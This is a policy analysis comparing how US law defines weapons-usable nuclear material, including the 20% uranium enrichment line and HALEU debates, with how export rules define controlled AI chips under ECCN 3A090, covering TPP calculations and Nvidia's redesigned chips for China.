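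Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the case for a lower limit unconvincing. They argued that the limit should be set by weighing proliferation risk against the technology's benefits, and that a lower one would have real drawbacks for reactor design. On whether material below 20% could be used in a weapon, the public evidence favors the critics of the 20% line, since Hafstad's memorandum and Mark's testimony both treat material between 10% and 20% as potentially usable. It is much harder for outsiders to judge how practical such a weapon would be, because the best evidence is classified.

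The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the US weapons stockpile, responded in January 2025. Its administrator, Jill Hruby, wrote that the agency regularly assessed HALEU risks and was finalizing plans to commission a National Academies report (Hruby (2025), in *NNSA Administrator Jill Hruby Issues Statement on Understanding and Assessing the Risks*). She listed reactor type, fuel quantity and fuel form alongside enrichment as important factors. No finished report seems to have appeared publicly since.

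In June, the NRC (2026) proposed new security rules for Category II material, including HALEU. Plants would have to provide "prompt" detection of theft, instead of the "early" detection now required, and take measures to delay anyone trying to remove material in bulk. The existing requirements date from 1979. The agency's explanation describes no change to the 20% line or the kilogram limits, so the proposal would tighten security requirements just below the line without moving it.

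*US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026), from the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), criticized most of the package but welcomed this part as a recognition that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed. Edwin Lyman, a coauthor of the *Science* article, directs nuclear power safety at UCS. The NRC's wording is more guarded and refers to post-9/11 security studies and the needs of new reactors. The rule was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different measure as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the same executive order.

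Lyman (2025) has worked on a quantity threshold in *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. Such a threshold would restore something like the second half of Hafstad's scheme, in which the danger of material enriched to between 10% and 20% depended on how much of it one holder had.

### Isotopes at the edge of the list

Uranium-233 is on the list, but the NRC's categories have no equivalent of the 20% line for it. Two kilograms count as Category I, the same as for plutonium, whatever else is in the batch. If a plant dissolved those two kilograms in a metric ton of uranium-238, the mixture would be about 0.2% uranium-233 and useless for a weapon without enrichment, but it would still contain a Category I quantity as the categories are worded. In 1998, researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory calculated that 12% uranium-233 was roughly equivalent to 20%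 uranium-235, and proposed treating anything below 12% as low enriched.

Neptunium-237 and americium raise the opposite problem, because they can sustain an explosive chain reaction but are not on the list. Both build up in reactor fuel. In 1999 the IAEA's board decided to monitor separated stocks, relying largely on information that governments supply voluntarily, but did not change the agency's definition of special fissionable material. That was a reasonable compromise when few plants separated either element, because redefinition would have required full accounting of material that is mostly inside used fuel. However, the legal list no longer matches the materials that worry inspectors.

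Nuclear material can also decay into an element that isn't on the list. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. After 14 years, a kilogram of plutonium that started with 100 grams of plutonium-241 will have about 50 grams less plutonium and nearly 50 grams of americium.

Plutonium-238 gives off so much heat that engineers use it to power spacecraft, and the same heat makes it a very poor weapon material. NRC's *Appendix M to Part 110* excludes plutonium that is more than 80% plutonium-238 from its export categories. The domestic definition has no such exception, so three kilograms of plutonium containing 85% plutonium-238 would be a Category I quantity domestically but fall outside the plutonium entry for export.

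Under the 80% line, radioactive decay alone can bring a batch of plutonium within the export categories. Plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years, far shorter than that of plutonium-239. If a batch is 82% plutonium-238 and 18% plutonium-239, then after about 16 years enough plutonium-238 will have decayed into uranium for its share of the remaining plutonium to fall to 80%, and the export categories will cover the batch.

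### The hope of denaturing

Several of these lines descend from an idea in a plan for international control published in March 1946. David Lilienthal led the group that wrote the plan for Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state. An international authority would own the dangerous materials and plants, while nations could run less dangerous reactors on "denatured" fuel, which meant uranium-235 or plutonium mixed with other isotopes of the same element that made it hard to use in a bomb. The boundary between denatured and ordinary material would therefore have helped determine what the authority had to control directly and what it could leave to nations.

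Within weeks, a panel of scientists from the wartime bomb project cautioned that denaturing alone would not provide safety. It is partly effective for uranium. Mixing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% with 3.7 kilograms of natural uranium gives 4.7 kilograms at 19.75%, and no chemical process can separate the isotopes again. But an owner with an enrichment plant could get back to 90% with only about a tenth of the original separative work.

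The hope mostly failed for plutonium. The isotopes that accumulate in ordinary reactor fuel make the material less convenient for weapons, but Kemp and colleagues note that people have made bombs from reactor-grade plutonium. The law reflects this by counting plutonium in any isotopic mixture, apart from the narrow exception for plutonium-238, whereas it draws a line between low and high enrichment for uranium.

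### The isotopic definition under the four tests

The isotopic definition is strongest on measurement, since competent laboratories will disagree about how to classify a uniform uranium sample only when its uranium-235 content is very close to 0.711% or 20%. Kilogram limits are harder to apply because an inspector has to find and add up all the material at a site, including scrap.

Uranium's isotopic makeup hardly changes over time. Plutonium's is less stable, and a batch can cross the 80% plutonium-238 line as it decays. The 20% enrichment line for uranium has not moved since 1954, although computing tools for weapon design have spread and reactor developers have begun to ask for tons of material that regulators once expected to see in kilograms.

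Designing around the basic definition is close to self-defeating, because an owner can't remove the isotope and keep the weapon potential. To bring a kilogram at 90% back down to the natural level, the owner would have to mix in 217 kilograms of tails at 0.3%, which undoes all 193 SWU of enrichment. Staying just under the 20% line is easier, since enriching fuel to 19.75% instead of 20% gives up only about a thousandth of the total enrichment effort.

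The basic definition is a broad and slightly incomplete guide to danger, since it includes reactor fuel that can't explode and leaves out neptunium. The chosen lines correct for some of this by matching the level of protection to the material, and most of the disagreement is about these lines.

Congress never made ownership depend on those chosen lines. The government's title to enriched uranium began just above the natural level, so the government owned a great deal of harmless material, but there was rarely doubt about who owned what. If title had begun at 20%, lowering the line to 10% would have transferred all uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% to the government. Under licensing, the same change would require more guards and stronger fences, but the owners would keep their fuel.

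## How US export rules define a controlled AI chip

Congress could define enriched uranium starting from the natural level of uranium-235, 0.711%, but BIS had no similar baseline for AI chips. Officials chose every threshold in ECCN 3A090 and also had to define the quantities that the thresholds apply to.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the full text of the entry. BIS has since changed which destinations require a license and how factories must treat the chips they make. The performance figures still apply, since Morrison Foerster lists no change to them among the amendments that took effect on November 19, 2026.

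### Calculating total processing performance

The main quantity is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions. Chip makers count each multiply-accumulate as two operations in their datasheets, which is why the formula contains a 2. An exporter who starts from a datasheet can therefore multiply the published speed by the bit length without doubling it.

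If the two numbers being multiplied have different bit lengths, the exporter uses the longer one. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds up their scores. BIS counts only the speed on "dense" data, not the higher speed many chips reach on "sparse" data, which has many zeros. A chip that handles several bit lengths gets the highest of its scores.

Nvidia's H200 shows where a peak figure comes from. The chip has 528 specialized multiplying units, each of which can do 512 multiply-accumulate operations on 16-bit numbers in one tick of the clock. The clock runs at up to 1.83 billion ticks a second during this work:

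528 × 512 × 1.83 billion = about 495 trillion

Doubling that gives about 989 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's datasheet lists 1,979 trillion, but that is the speed on sparse data, so an exporter has to halve it to 989.5 trillion. Multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 15,832. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which have half as many bits, so the score is the same. On the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for precise simulations, it performs 67 trillion operations a second and would score only 4,288, but the rules count the highest score.

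Multiplying by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher just because it works on shorter numbers. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticize Huang's law, a popular measure of Nvidia's progress, for treating 16-bit and 4-bit operations as equivalent, which they found nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. The TPP formula mostly avoids this problem, although the B300 is an exception.

### The thresholds in ECCN 3A090

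BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon, and one packaged chip can contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface and which all leading-edge factories use. It excludes memory dies and logic dies made with older, flat transistors. These exclusions presumably stop a designer from lowering a chip's density by adding cheap silicon that adds little performance. BIS counts the whole area of each included die, even parts the maker has switched off.

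| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

A chip reaches a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 600 trillion 8-bit ones. A chip with a TPP of 1,600 still falls under 3A090.a if its logic fits into about 270 square millimeters. The density floor in 3A090.b.1, 1.6 TPP per square millimeter, excludes very little. Factories can print a die of at most about 858 square millimeters in one exposure, so a modern single-die chip with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of at least 2.8. A chip with that TPP would need several dies with a combined area of more than 1,500 square millimeters to fall below 1.6.

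Paragraphs 3A090.a and 3A090.b overlap in one place. A chip with a TPP of 6,000 and 1,500 square millimeters of logic has a density of 4, so it meets both 3A090.a.1 and 3A090.b.2. The stricter treatment under 3A090.a presumably applies.

The difference matters because exporters of data center chips under 3A090.b can use a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing. For a shipment to China, the exporter notifies BIS in advance and may ship if BIS doesn't object. An April 2024 rule (BIS, 2024) describes a companion exception for most other restricted countries, which requires no notice. Exporters of data center chips under 3A090.a can't use either exception, so they have to apply for a license.

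The rules are looser for chips not designed or marketed for data centers. If such a chip has a TPP below 4,800, neither 3A090.a nor 3A090.b covers it, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or more, the entry covers the chip, but the exporter can use the two exceptions.

Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory dies and usually sits beside an AI processor. It applies if the memory's bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. A stack that occupies 110 square millimeters and delivers 800 gigabytes per second has a ratio of about 7.3, more than three times the threshold. The paragraph doesn't cover memory that a manufacturer has already packaged with a processor if the package's dominant function is processing.

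Neither memory bandwidth nor interconnect bandwidth affects whether 3A090.a or 3A090.b applies to a finished AI chip. The omission matters because memory bandwidth can limit how fast a chatbot replies more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's H20, for example, combined fast memory with a low TPP.

### Why BIS dropped interconnect bandwidth

The definition originally included interconnect bandwidth. In October 2022, BIS announced its first controls on advanced AI chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They covered a chip only if it scored at least 4,800 on an earlier version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

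Nvidia's A100, its leading data center chip until that year, just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its links to other chips run at 600 gigabytes a second. Including the links made sense because slow ones hold back large training runs. But a chip that scored 10,000 with links at 599 gigabytes a second would have been outside the entry. Nvidia soon sold the A800 and H800 in China, with slower links but almost the same arithmetic speed.

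BIS removed the interconnect condition in October 2023. From then on, a data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 needed a license for China, however slow its links were. Slower links make a cluster less efficient, but engineers can partly compensate by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less data.

Removing that condition left another gap, because a buyer could assemble a powerful cluster from many smaller chips, each with a TPP below 4,800. BIS presented performance density as a way to preempt such workarounds. Suppose a company sells a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and a die area of 300 square millimeters. Six of them have a combined TPP of 12,000. Each chip is below 4,800 but has a performance density of about 6.7, so all six fall under 3A090.a.2.

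The same rule also clarified how to calculate a chip's performance. The 2022 entry multiplied bit length by "TOPS", or trillions of operations per second, but a commenter pointed out that the entry didn't define an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition. If a multiply-accumulate counted as one operation instead of two, the A100 would score 2,496, far below the threshold for control. BIS (2023) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous, worked with an advisory committee of technical experts, and replaced it with TPP. The agency had considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the old calculation but decided to simplify the text instead.

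The rule itself contained some confusion. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, BIS replied that it was retaining that parameter in the revised entry, but the entry's current text contains no transfer rate figure.

### Six chips under the current definition

The table applies the current thresholds to six Nvidia products. The speeds are Nvidia's published peaks for dense data, and the B300's area is approximate.

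| Product | Market | TPP | Logic area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | data centers | 1,940 | 294.5 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| L40 | data centers | 2,896 | 608.5 | 4.8 | 3A090.b |
| RTX 4080 | gaming | 3,118 | 378.6 | 8.2 | not covered |
| RTX 4090 | gaming | 5,285 | 608.5 | 8.7 | 3A090.a, exceptions available |
| H200 | data centers | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |
| B300 | data centers | 56,000 | about 1,600 | about 35 | 3A090.a |

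The H200 is clearly covered, with a TPP more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, exceeds the threshold by only about 10%. Its chip performs 330.3 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 5,285 (330.3 × 16). If its TPP had been 4,799, the entry wouldn't have covered it, because Nvidia sells it for gaming.

Among the smaller products, faster chips don't always face stricter controls. The L4 is the slowest of the six, yet exporting it to China requires a full license because it has a high performance density and Nvidia sells it for data centers. The L40 is about 50% faster but can be exported under the notification procedure. The RTX 4080 is faster than either and needs no license under this entry.

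BIS uses density to catch chips that buyers could combine, and the market test to spare consumer products. But the results are odd if the aim is to rank chips by how much they could contribute to a dangerous project. A gaming card does the same arithmetic in a data center as at home, although its memory and cooling often make it a less convenient choice.

The L40 and RTX 4090 also use the same die design. The L40 has slightly more of the die's processing cores switched on, but the peak performance Nvidia publishes for it gives a TPP of 2,896, little more than half the RTX 4090's 5,285. An inspector who examined only the silicon would have trouble explaining the difference.

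### How 4-bit arithmetic changes the B300's score

The B300 went on sale in 2025. Its score depends on whether the calculation includes its speed on 4-bit numbers:

| Bit length | Peak speed, dense data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,250 trillion a second | 36,000 |
| 8 | 4,500 trillion a second | 36,000 |
| 4 | about 14,000 trillion a second | about 56,000 |

Going from 16 bits to 8 exactly doubles the speed, so the score doesn't change. Going from 8 bits to 4 roughly triples the speed, so the score rises, because Nvidia sped up the 4-bit circuits more than the others. BIS uses the highest score, so the B300's TPP is about 56,000.

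Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that a recent change in the export rules cut the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips to 3.54 times. That is the ratio of 56,000 to the H200's 15,832, so they seem to have used the 4-bit figure. With the 16-bit figure, the gap would be 2.3 times.

Both figures are correct, but they describe different kinds of work. Four-bit numbers are precise enough to run many models, but developers have usually trained models with longer numbers. A company that bought the B300 mainly for 16-bit training would get about 2.3 times as much arithmetic from it as from an H200, even though its legal score is 3.5 times as high.

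Counting 4-bit operations makes no difference under 3A090.a, since both scores are far above 4,800. It matters for any rule that adds up TPP across many chips, such as the November 2026 limit on remote access. With 4-bit operations counted, 36 B300s would have the same total TPP as 56 B300s without them.

### Chips inside other products, and chips without datasheets

The rules still apply if an exporter installs the chip in a server first. Computers that contain a 3A090 chip have their own entry, ECCN 4A090, and BIS has added paragraphs ending in ".z" to other entries for similar products. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that its May 2026 guidance on companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries covered these products as well as bare chips.

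One commenter on the 2022 rule objected that a single chip could subject an entire civilian machine to export controls. BIS refused to make an exception because people could then evade the controls by putting chips into larger products. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1946 through its clause on artificially enriched material.

ECCN 4A090 covers general-purpose computers, which, according to BIS, don't include machines such as DNA-sequencing appliances. A gaming laptop is also outside 4A090 and the ".z" paragraphs if the data center exclusion removes its chip from 3A090.

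A company such as TSMC, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know how fast a finished chip will be, and a dishonest customer could understate its speed. Since January 2025, BIS has therefore told factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. They must overcome that presumption before they can ship the chip without meeting the license requirements for 3A090.a.

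Under BIS's 2025 text, they can do so with a datasheet or other attestation from a chip designer that BIS has approved or that meets its criteria for an authorized designer. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The limit is higher in later years for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

The simplest way to estimate a chip's transistor count is to multiply the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimeter. At 120 million per square millimeter, a 200-square-millimeter die has at most 24 billion transistors and passes, while a 300-square-millimeter die could have up to 36 billion. Real designs are rarely that dense, so in a close case the factory can use design software to estimate the count from the layout file.

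Transistor counts are only a rough guide to TPP. The chip in the RTX 4080 has about 46 billion transistors and would exceed the transistor limit, although 3A090 doesn't cover it. But a factory can check a chip's transistor count without trusting the customer, which it can't do with a claim about speed. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security gave designers in places where receiving AI chips requires a license fewer ways to overcome the presumption.

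### Measuring a chip

An inspector can use an isotopic assay to measure the enrichment of material in an unlabeled can without the owner's help, whereas the TPP calculation relies on figures the manufacturer has published. BIS assumes that a chip's peak speed is the highest value the maker claims in its "annual or brochure" ("annual" is probably a misprint for "manual").

In one respect, this makes TPP easier to determine than enrichment. Two exporters using the same H200 datasheet will both calculate 15,832, without a laboratory or sampling error. But their agreement doesn't confirm the figure, because both rely on the maker's stated speed. If the maker has understated it, both will be wrong by the same amount.

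Without a trustworthy datasheet, an inspector could run the chip and time it, but practical work rarely reaches the theoretical peak. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on Nvidia's H100, which has the same peak as the H200, each chip averaged about 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second, roughly 40% of the peak. That rate would give a score of 6,400 instead of 15,832. A program written only to multiply large grids of numbers would get closer, but heat, power limits and waiting for memory would still keep it below the peak.

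A speed test therefore gives only a minimum value for a chip's TPP. If an unlabeled chip performs 400 trillion 16-bit operations a second on dense data, its TPP is certainly above 4,800. If it manages only 250 trillion, the inspector knows that its TPP is at least 4,000 but not whether it is below 4,800, because the test program may be poor or the manufacturer may have disabled some of the chip's units in software. An assay, by contrast, can err in either direction, and the laboratory knows roughly by how much.

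The score also depends on how the manufacturer configures the chip, whereas a piece of uranium has the same enrichment in any container. Nvidia also sells the B300's processor in the GB300, where it allows more power and publishes a 4-bit peak of about 15,000 trillion operations a second. That gives a score of 60,000, about 7% higher than in the B300.

Part of the definition depends on whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. No instrument can measure that, so officials have to look at advertising, cooling, customers and similar evidence. Die area is easy to check, since anyone who opens the package can measure the silicon.

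### Independent testing of shipments to China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security made independent laboratory tests a condition of case-by-case review for chips bound for China or Macau. To qualify, a chip must also have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is under both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

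Before each shipment leaves the United States, the laboratory must confirm that four figures are "at or below" those in the license application:

- TPP.
- Total DRAM bandwidth, which is the combined speed of the chip's connections to its working memory, whether or not that memory is in the same package.
- Interconnect bandwidth, which counts traffic in both directions over all the chip's inputs and outputs but leaves out links to other chips in the same package.
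- The capacity of the working memory in the same package, which for the H200 is 141 gigabytes.

Interconnect bandwidth has thus returned as a figure the exporter must report, although it has no threshold. The exporter must also state the chip's peak power consumption at maximum TPP and explain any change in the specifications since the model first shipped.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. It can't have a financial stake in the exporter, the customer or any other party to the deal, or earn anything from the export beyond its fee. A company based in China or another embargoed country can't control it. BIS can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason. Exporters who rely on that laboratory then lose access to case-by-case review until they find a replacement.

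The laboratory may choose a representative sample from a batch, and the rule sets no sample size. Chips of one model are far more alike than handfuls of nuclear scrap, so testing a few is enough to show that the stated specification is wrong for the whole batch. A mixed shipment is harder to detect. If an exporter hides 50 faster chips among 1,000, a laboratory that tests 20 at random will miss them all a little over a third of the time. It would need to test about 60 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

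A speed test can prove only that a chip is at least as fast as the result, so it cannot show on its own that the chip is "at or below" a performance limit. To rule out a higher peak, the laboratory also has to know how many multiplying units the chip has, how fast their clock can run and whether software is limiting any of them. Most of that information comes from the manufacturer.

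## Chips redesigned to fall below the thresholds

A chip's manufacturer chooses and publishes the figures that determine the chip's legal status. The number of multiplying units, the clock speed, the memory and the links to other chips can be set largely independently. If a legal definition depends on one of these, the manufacturer can reduce it below the threshold and leave the rest unchanged. Nvidia, for example, can switch off some of the multiplying units or slow the links, and chip makers already routinely sell partly disabled dies as cheaper models.

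A definition is engineerable if the regulated party can choose the value of the property it uses. The owner of uranium can choose its enrichment too, but a reactor operator who switches from weapon-grade fuel to fuel enriched to 19.75% gives up most of what made the fuel dangerous. How much a chip maker gives up depends on how well the performance measure in the law reflects what makes the chip useful. Nvidia has redesigned chips for China to fall below the thresholds in two versions of the US definition, and the losses ranged from almost nothing to most of the chip's arithmetic performance.

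### The A800 and H800

The 2022 definition covered a chip only if it had both fast arithmetic and fast links, so Nvidia could avoid it by missing either condition. The A800, which reached Chinese server makers that November, kept the A100's arithmetic speed but cut the link speed from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. eeNews Europe reported that the A800's specification, posted by a Chinese distributor, otherwise appeared to match the A100's.

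Nvidia told Reuters, in a story carried by Euronews (2022), that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit. It also said production had begun in the third quarter. Nvidia's fiscal third quarter ended on October 30, so the chip was in production at most about three weeks after BIS announced the rule. The company had time to prepare because officials had told it in August that they were restricting the A100, and slowing the links of an existing chip takes far less work than designing a new one.

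In March 2023 Nvidia did the same with the H100, its next flagship. The South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reported that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800. An industry source quoted by Asia Financial said its links ran at about half the H100's speed. The H800 still did 16-bit arithmetic as fast as the H100, which would give it a TPP of about 15,800 under the current formula, more than three times the threshold.

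DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s despite their slower links, after arranging the work to reduce traffic between chips. BIS acknowledged in October 2023 that some chips outside the original definition offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the interconnect condition, and both the A800 and the H800 came under 3A090.a.

### The H20 and RTX 4090D

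Once link speed no longer counted, Nvidia kept the links fast and cut computing performance instead. The H20 has the same 900-gigabyte links as the original H100 but performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, about 15% as many. Its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the H100's die area as 814 square millimeters. If the H20 uses the same die, its performance density is about 2.9.

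| Paragraph | TPP of 2,368 | Density of 2.9 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a.1 | less than half of the required 4,800 | no condition | not covered |
| 3A090.a.2 | above the 1,600 minimum | below the required 5.92 | not covered |
| 3A090.b.1 | 32 short of the required 2,400 | within the range of 1.6 to 5.92 | not covered |
| 3A090.b.2 | above the 1,600 minimum | below the required 3.2 | not covered |

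The density stays below 3.2 for any die area above 740 square millimeters, so the result doesn't depend on the exact area. Using a large die helped Nvidia because disabling units lowers the TPP but not the area that BIS counts, so the density falls too.

Del Sozzo and colleagues list the H20, L20 and L2 as the best Nvidia data center chips that companies could export under the 2023 thresholds. The RTX 4090D is a version of the RTX 4090 gaming card for the Chinese market, with about 11% of the processing cores switched off. All four sit just below a line, as Nvidia's published speeds show:

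| Product | TPP | Density | Nearest line | Distance below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.14 | density of 3.2 | 1.8% |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 | 3.5% |
| RTX 4090D | 4,707 | 7.7 | TPP of 4,800, for chips not meant for data centers | 1.9% |

We would expect such margins from any manufacturer that knows the threshold and wants to sell the best legal product. They also show that the threshold's exact position has little to do with danger. BIS wrote 3A090.b to cover chips that a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" could use to train large AI systems. An actor who could do that with 10,000 chips at a TPP of 2,400 could do it with 10,135 H20s.

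The redesigns reduced performance by very different amounts, though. The RTX 4090D had a ninth less arithmetic performance than the original card, which a gamer might barely notice. The H20 had 85% less than the H800 it replaced, which made it a much worse chip for training. Judged by arithmetic performance alone, the 2023 definition had the effect BIS wanted.

### Why the H20 mattered despite its low score

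Nvidia reduced the H20's arithmetic performance but not its memory, which affects neither TPP nor performance density. The chip came with 96 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 gigabytes a second on the standard H100.

Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a model. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) calculates how many operations one version of the H100 must do per byte of data before arithmetic speed becomes the limit instead. That version can do 835 trillion operations a second and its memory delivers 3.9 trillion bytes a second, which gives about 214 operations per byte. The same calculation for the H20 gives 37, so its arithmetic units spend much less time idle for lack of data.

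Consider a model with 70 billion weights, each stored as an 8-bit number. To produce one word for one user, a chip reads 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. If several users are waiting, the chip can read the weights once and use them for everybody, but it has to repeat the arithmetic for each user. At peak speeds, the times in milliseconds are:

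| Step | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights once | 17.5 | 20.9 |
| Arithmetic for 1 user | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Arithmetic for 40 users | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| Arithmetic for 300 users | 142 | 21.2 |

The chip reads and calculates at the same time, so the slower step determines its speed. With one user, the H20 produces about 57 words a second and the H100 about 48. The H20 is still slightly ahead with 40 users, but with 300, the H100 is almost seven times as fast. Real systems also have to read stored data separately for each conversation, which favors the H20.

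Nvidia was already selling faster memory as an upgrade in its own right. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, the H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and its larger, faster memory is aimed at the text-generation stage of running a model.

Demand for the H20 rose with demand for running models. According to heise's *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, Chinese companies at first rejected Nvidia's export chips, then reportedly ordered more H20s in early 2025 to run DeepSeek's models. Some of those orders may have been stockpiling, since many buyers expected new restrictions. DeepSeek had just released a model that writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, so chips have to generate much more text. Developers also train such models by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding the successful attempts, so a chip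 that is good at running models is also useful for part of their training.

### The April 2025 notice

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20 to China, and on April 14 it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the requirement as covering the H20 and "any other circuits achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Fortune (2025) reported that the controls also covered AMD's MI308, a rival chip, and equivalents.

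The published thresholds did not cover the H20, and BIS did not change them. Instead, it used its power to require a license by notifying a company directly. In December 2023, Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a threshold and the chip still enabled AI work, she would control it the very next day. The license requirement for the H20 came 16 months later, under the next administration.

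The notice in effect created a second definition, which compares chips with a specific product, the H20. Nvidia's summary of the notice doesn't explain how to combine memory bandwidth and link speed. A chip with memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes a second would presumably need a license however slow its links were. It is less clear whether a chip with 3,900 gigabytes a second and links slightly faster than the H20's would need one.

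Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the notice arrived, and could not ship another $2.5 billion worth (NVIDIA, 2025). It first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments, but eventually recorded $4.5 billion. In August the government licensed some sales to particular Chinese customers, which brought in only about $60 million. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but they published no regulation requiring it.

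A licensing agency can fix a definition with a private letter to the manufacturer because it only has to reach the few companies that export the chips. A government that owned every chip meeting a definition would have a harder time, because changing the definition could transfer title to chips that other people had already bought, and a private letter to the manufacturer would be a poor way to do that.

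By February 2026, Nvidia listed TPP, performance density, interconnect bandwidth and memory bandwidth as the figures that mattered for exports to China. It said it could not make a competitive data center product that both the US and Chinese governments would approve. The added parameters left it less room for another redesign, and the Chinese government was also discouraging customers from buying Nvidia's data center chips, including those designed to comply with US rules.

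### Does redesign defeat the thresholds?

Gupta, Walker and Reddie argued in *Whack-a-Chip* (2024) that controls based on hardware thresholds were largely futile. They examined code and documentation that the Chinese technology company Tencent had published with its AI models, mainly Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024. Tencent stated in the documentation that it had trained Hunyuan-Large on H20s. The code was consistent with this because it used features found only on fairly recent Nvidia data center chips, but the code alone wasn't enough to identify which chip Tencent had used.

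Hunyuan-Large performed as well as the best openly available models on several tests. Gupta and colleagues credited efficient software for much of this performance. Tencent used a design that activates only part of the model for each word, worked mostly with 16-bit numbers, and split the model's data across many chips in a way that limited traffic between them. Gupta and colleagues also thought the H20's large memory helped, since more of the model fits on each chip. They predicted that manufacturers would keep making chips just below each new threshold and that Chinese companies would keep training good models on them.

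The paper's finding that Tencent trained a strong model on a chip below the threshold seems solid. We can learn much less from it about whether the threshold made training harder, because the paper doesn't estimate how many H20s Tencent used or for how long. The paper also says the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing a news story whose headline gives a 28% reduction. The H20's peak arithmetic performance for AI is 15% of the H100's.

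A rough calculation shows how many more H20s than H100s it takes to train a large model. Tencent reported that Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each word and that it trained the model on about 7 trillion words or pieces of words. Training takes around six operations per active weight per word, which comes to 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. If the chips averaged 40% of their peak speed, Tencent could have finished in 90 days with about 4,700 H20s or about 700 H100s.

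Meta reported using 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 17 times as many, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which came out a few months earlier. On the same assumptions, that would have taken about 83,000 H20s. The threshold made training on that scale much more expensive for a Chinese company but not impossible. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in early 2025 would amount to about 380,000 chips at an assumed price of $12,000 each.

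Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on building verification and usage limits into AI chips, took a more favorable view of thresholds. They wrote that the October 2023 definition was imperfect but appeared to have covered the relevant chips, and that widespread smuggling had replaced legal workarounds. In response to the argument about software, they wrote that more efficient methods let people do more with weak chips but also help those with strong chips, who should therefore stay ahead.

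The smuggling is evidence for the definition. Chinese companies could buy H20s legally, but some buyers accepted the expense and legal risk of obtaining controlled chips, which they would have had little reason to do if the H20 had been a close substitute. Gupta and colleagues found Tencent researchers reporting work on A100s and H100s, though a company could have bought A100s before the controls began.

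Aarne and Petrie's claim that the 2023 definition covered all the relevant chips holds up fairly well for chips used in large training runs but poorly for chips used to run models, because the definition ignored memory. In April 2025, the month their paper is dated, the government decided that the H20 needed a license after all.

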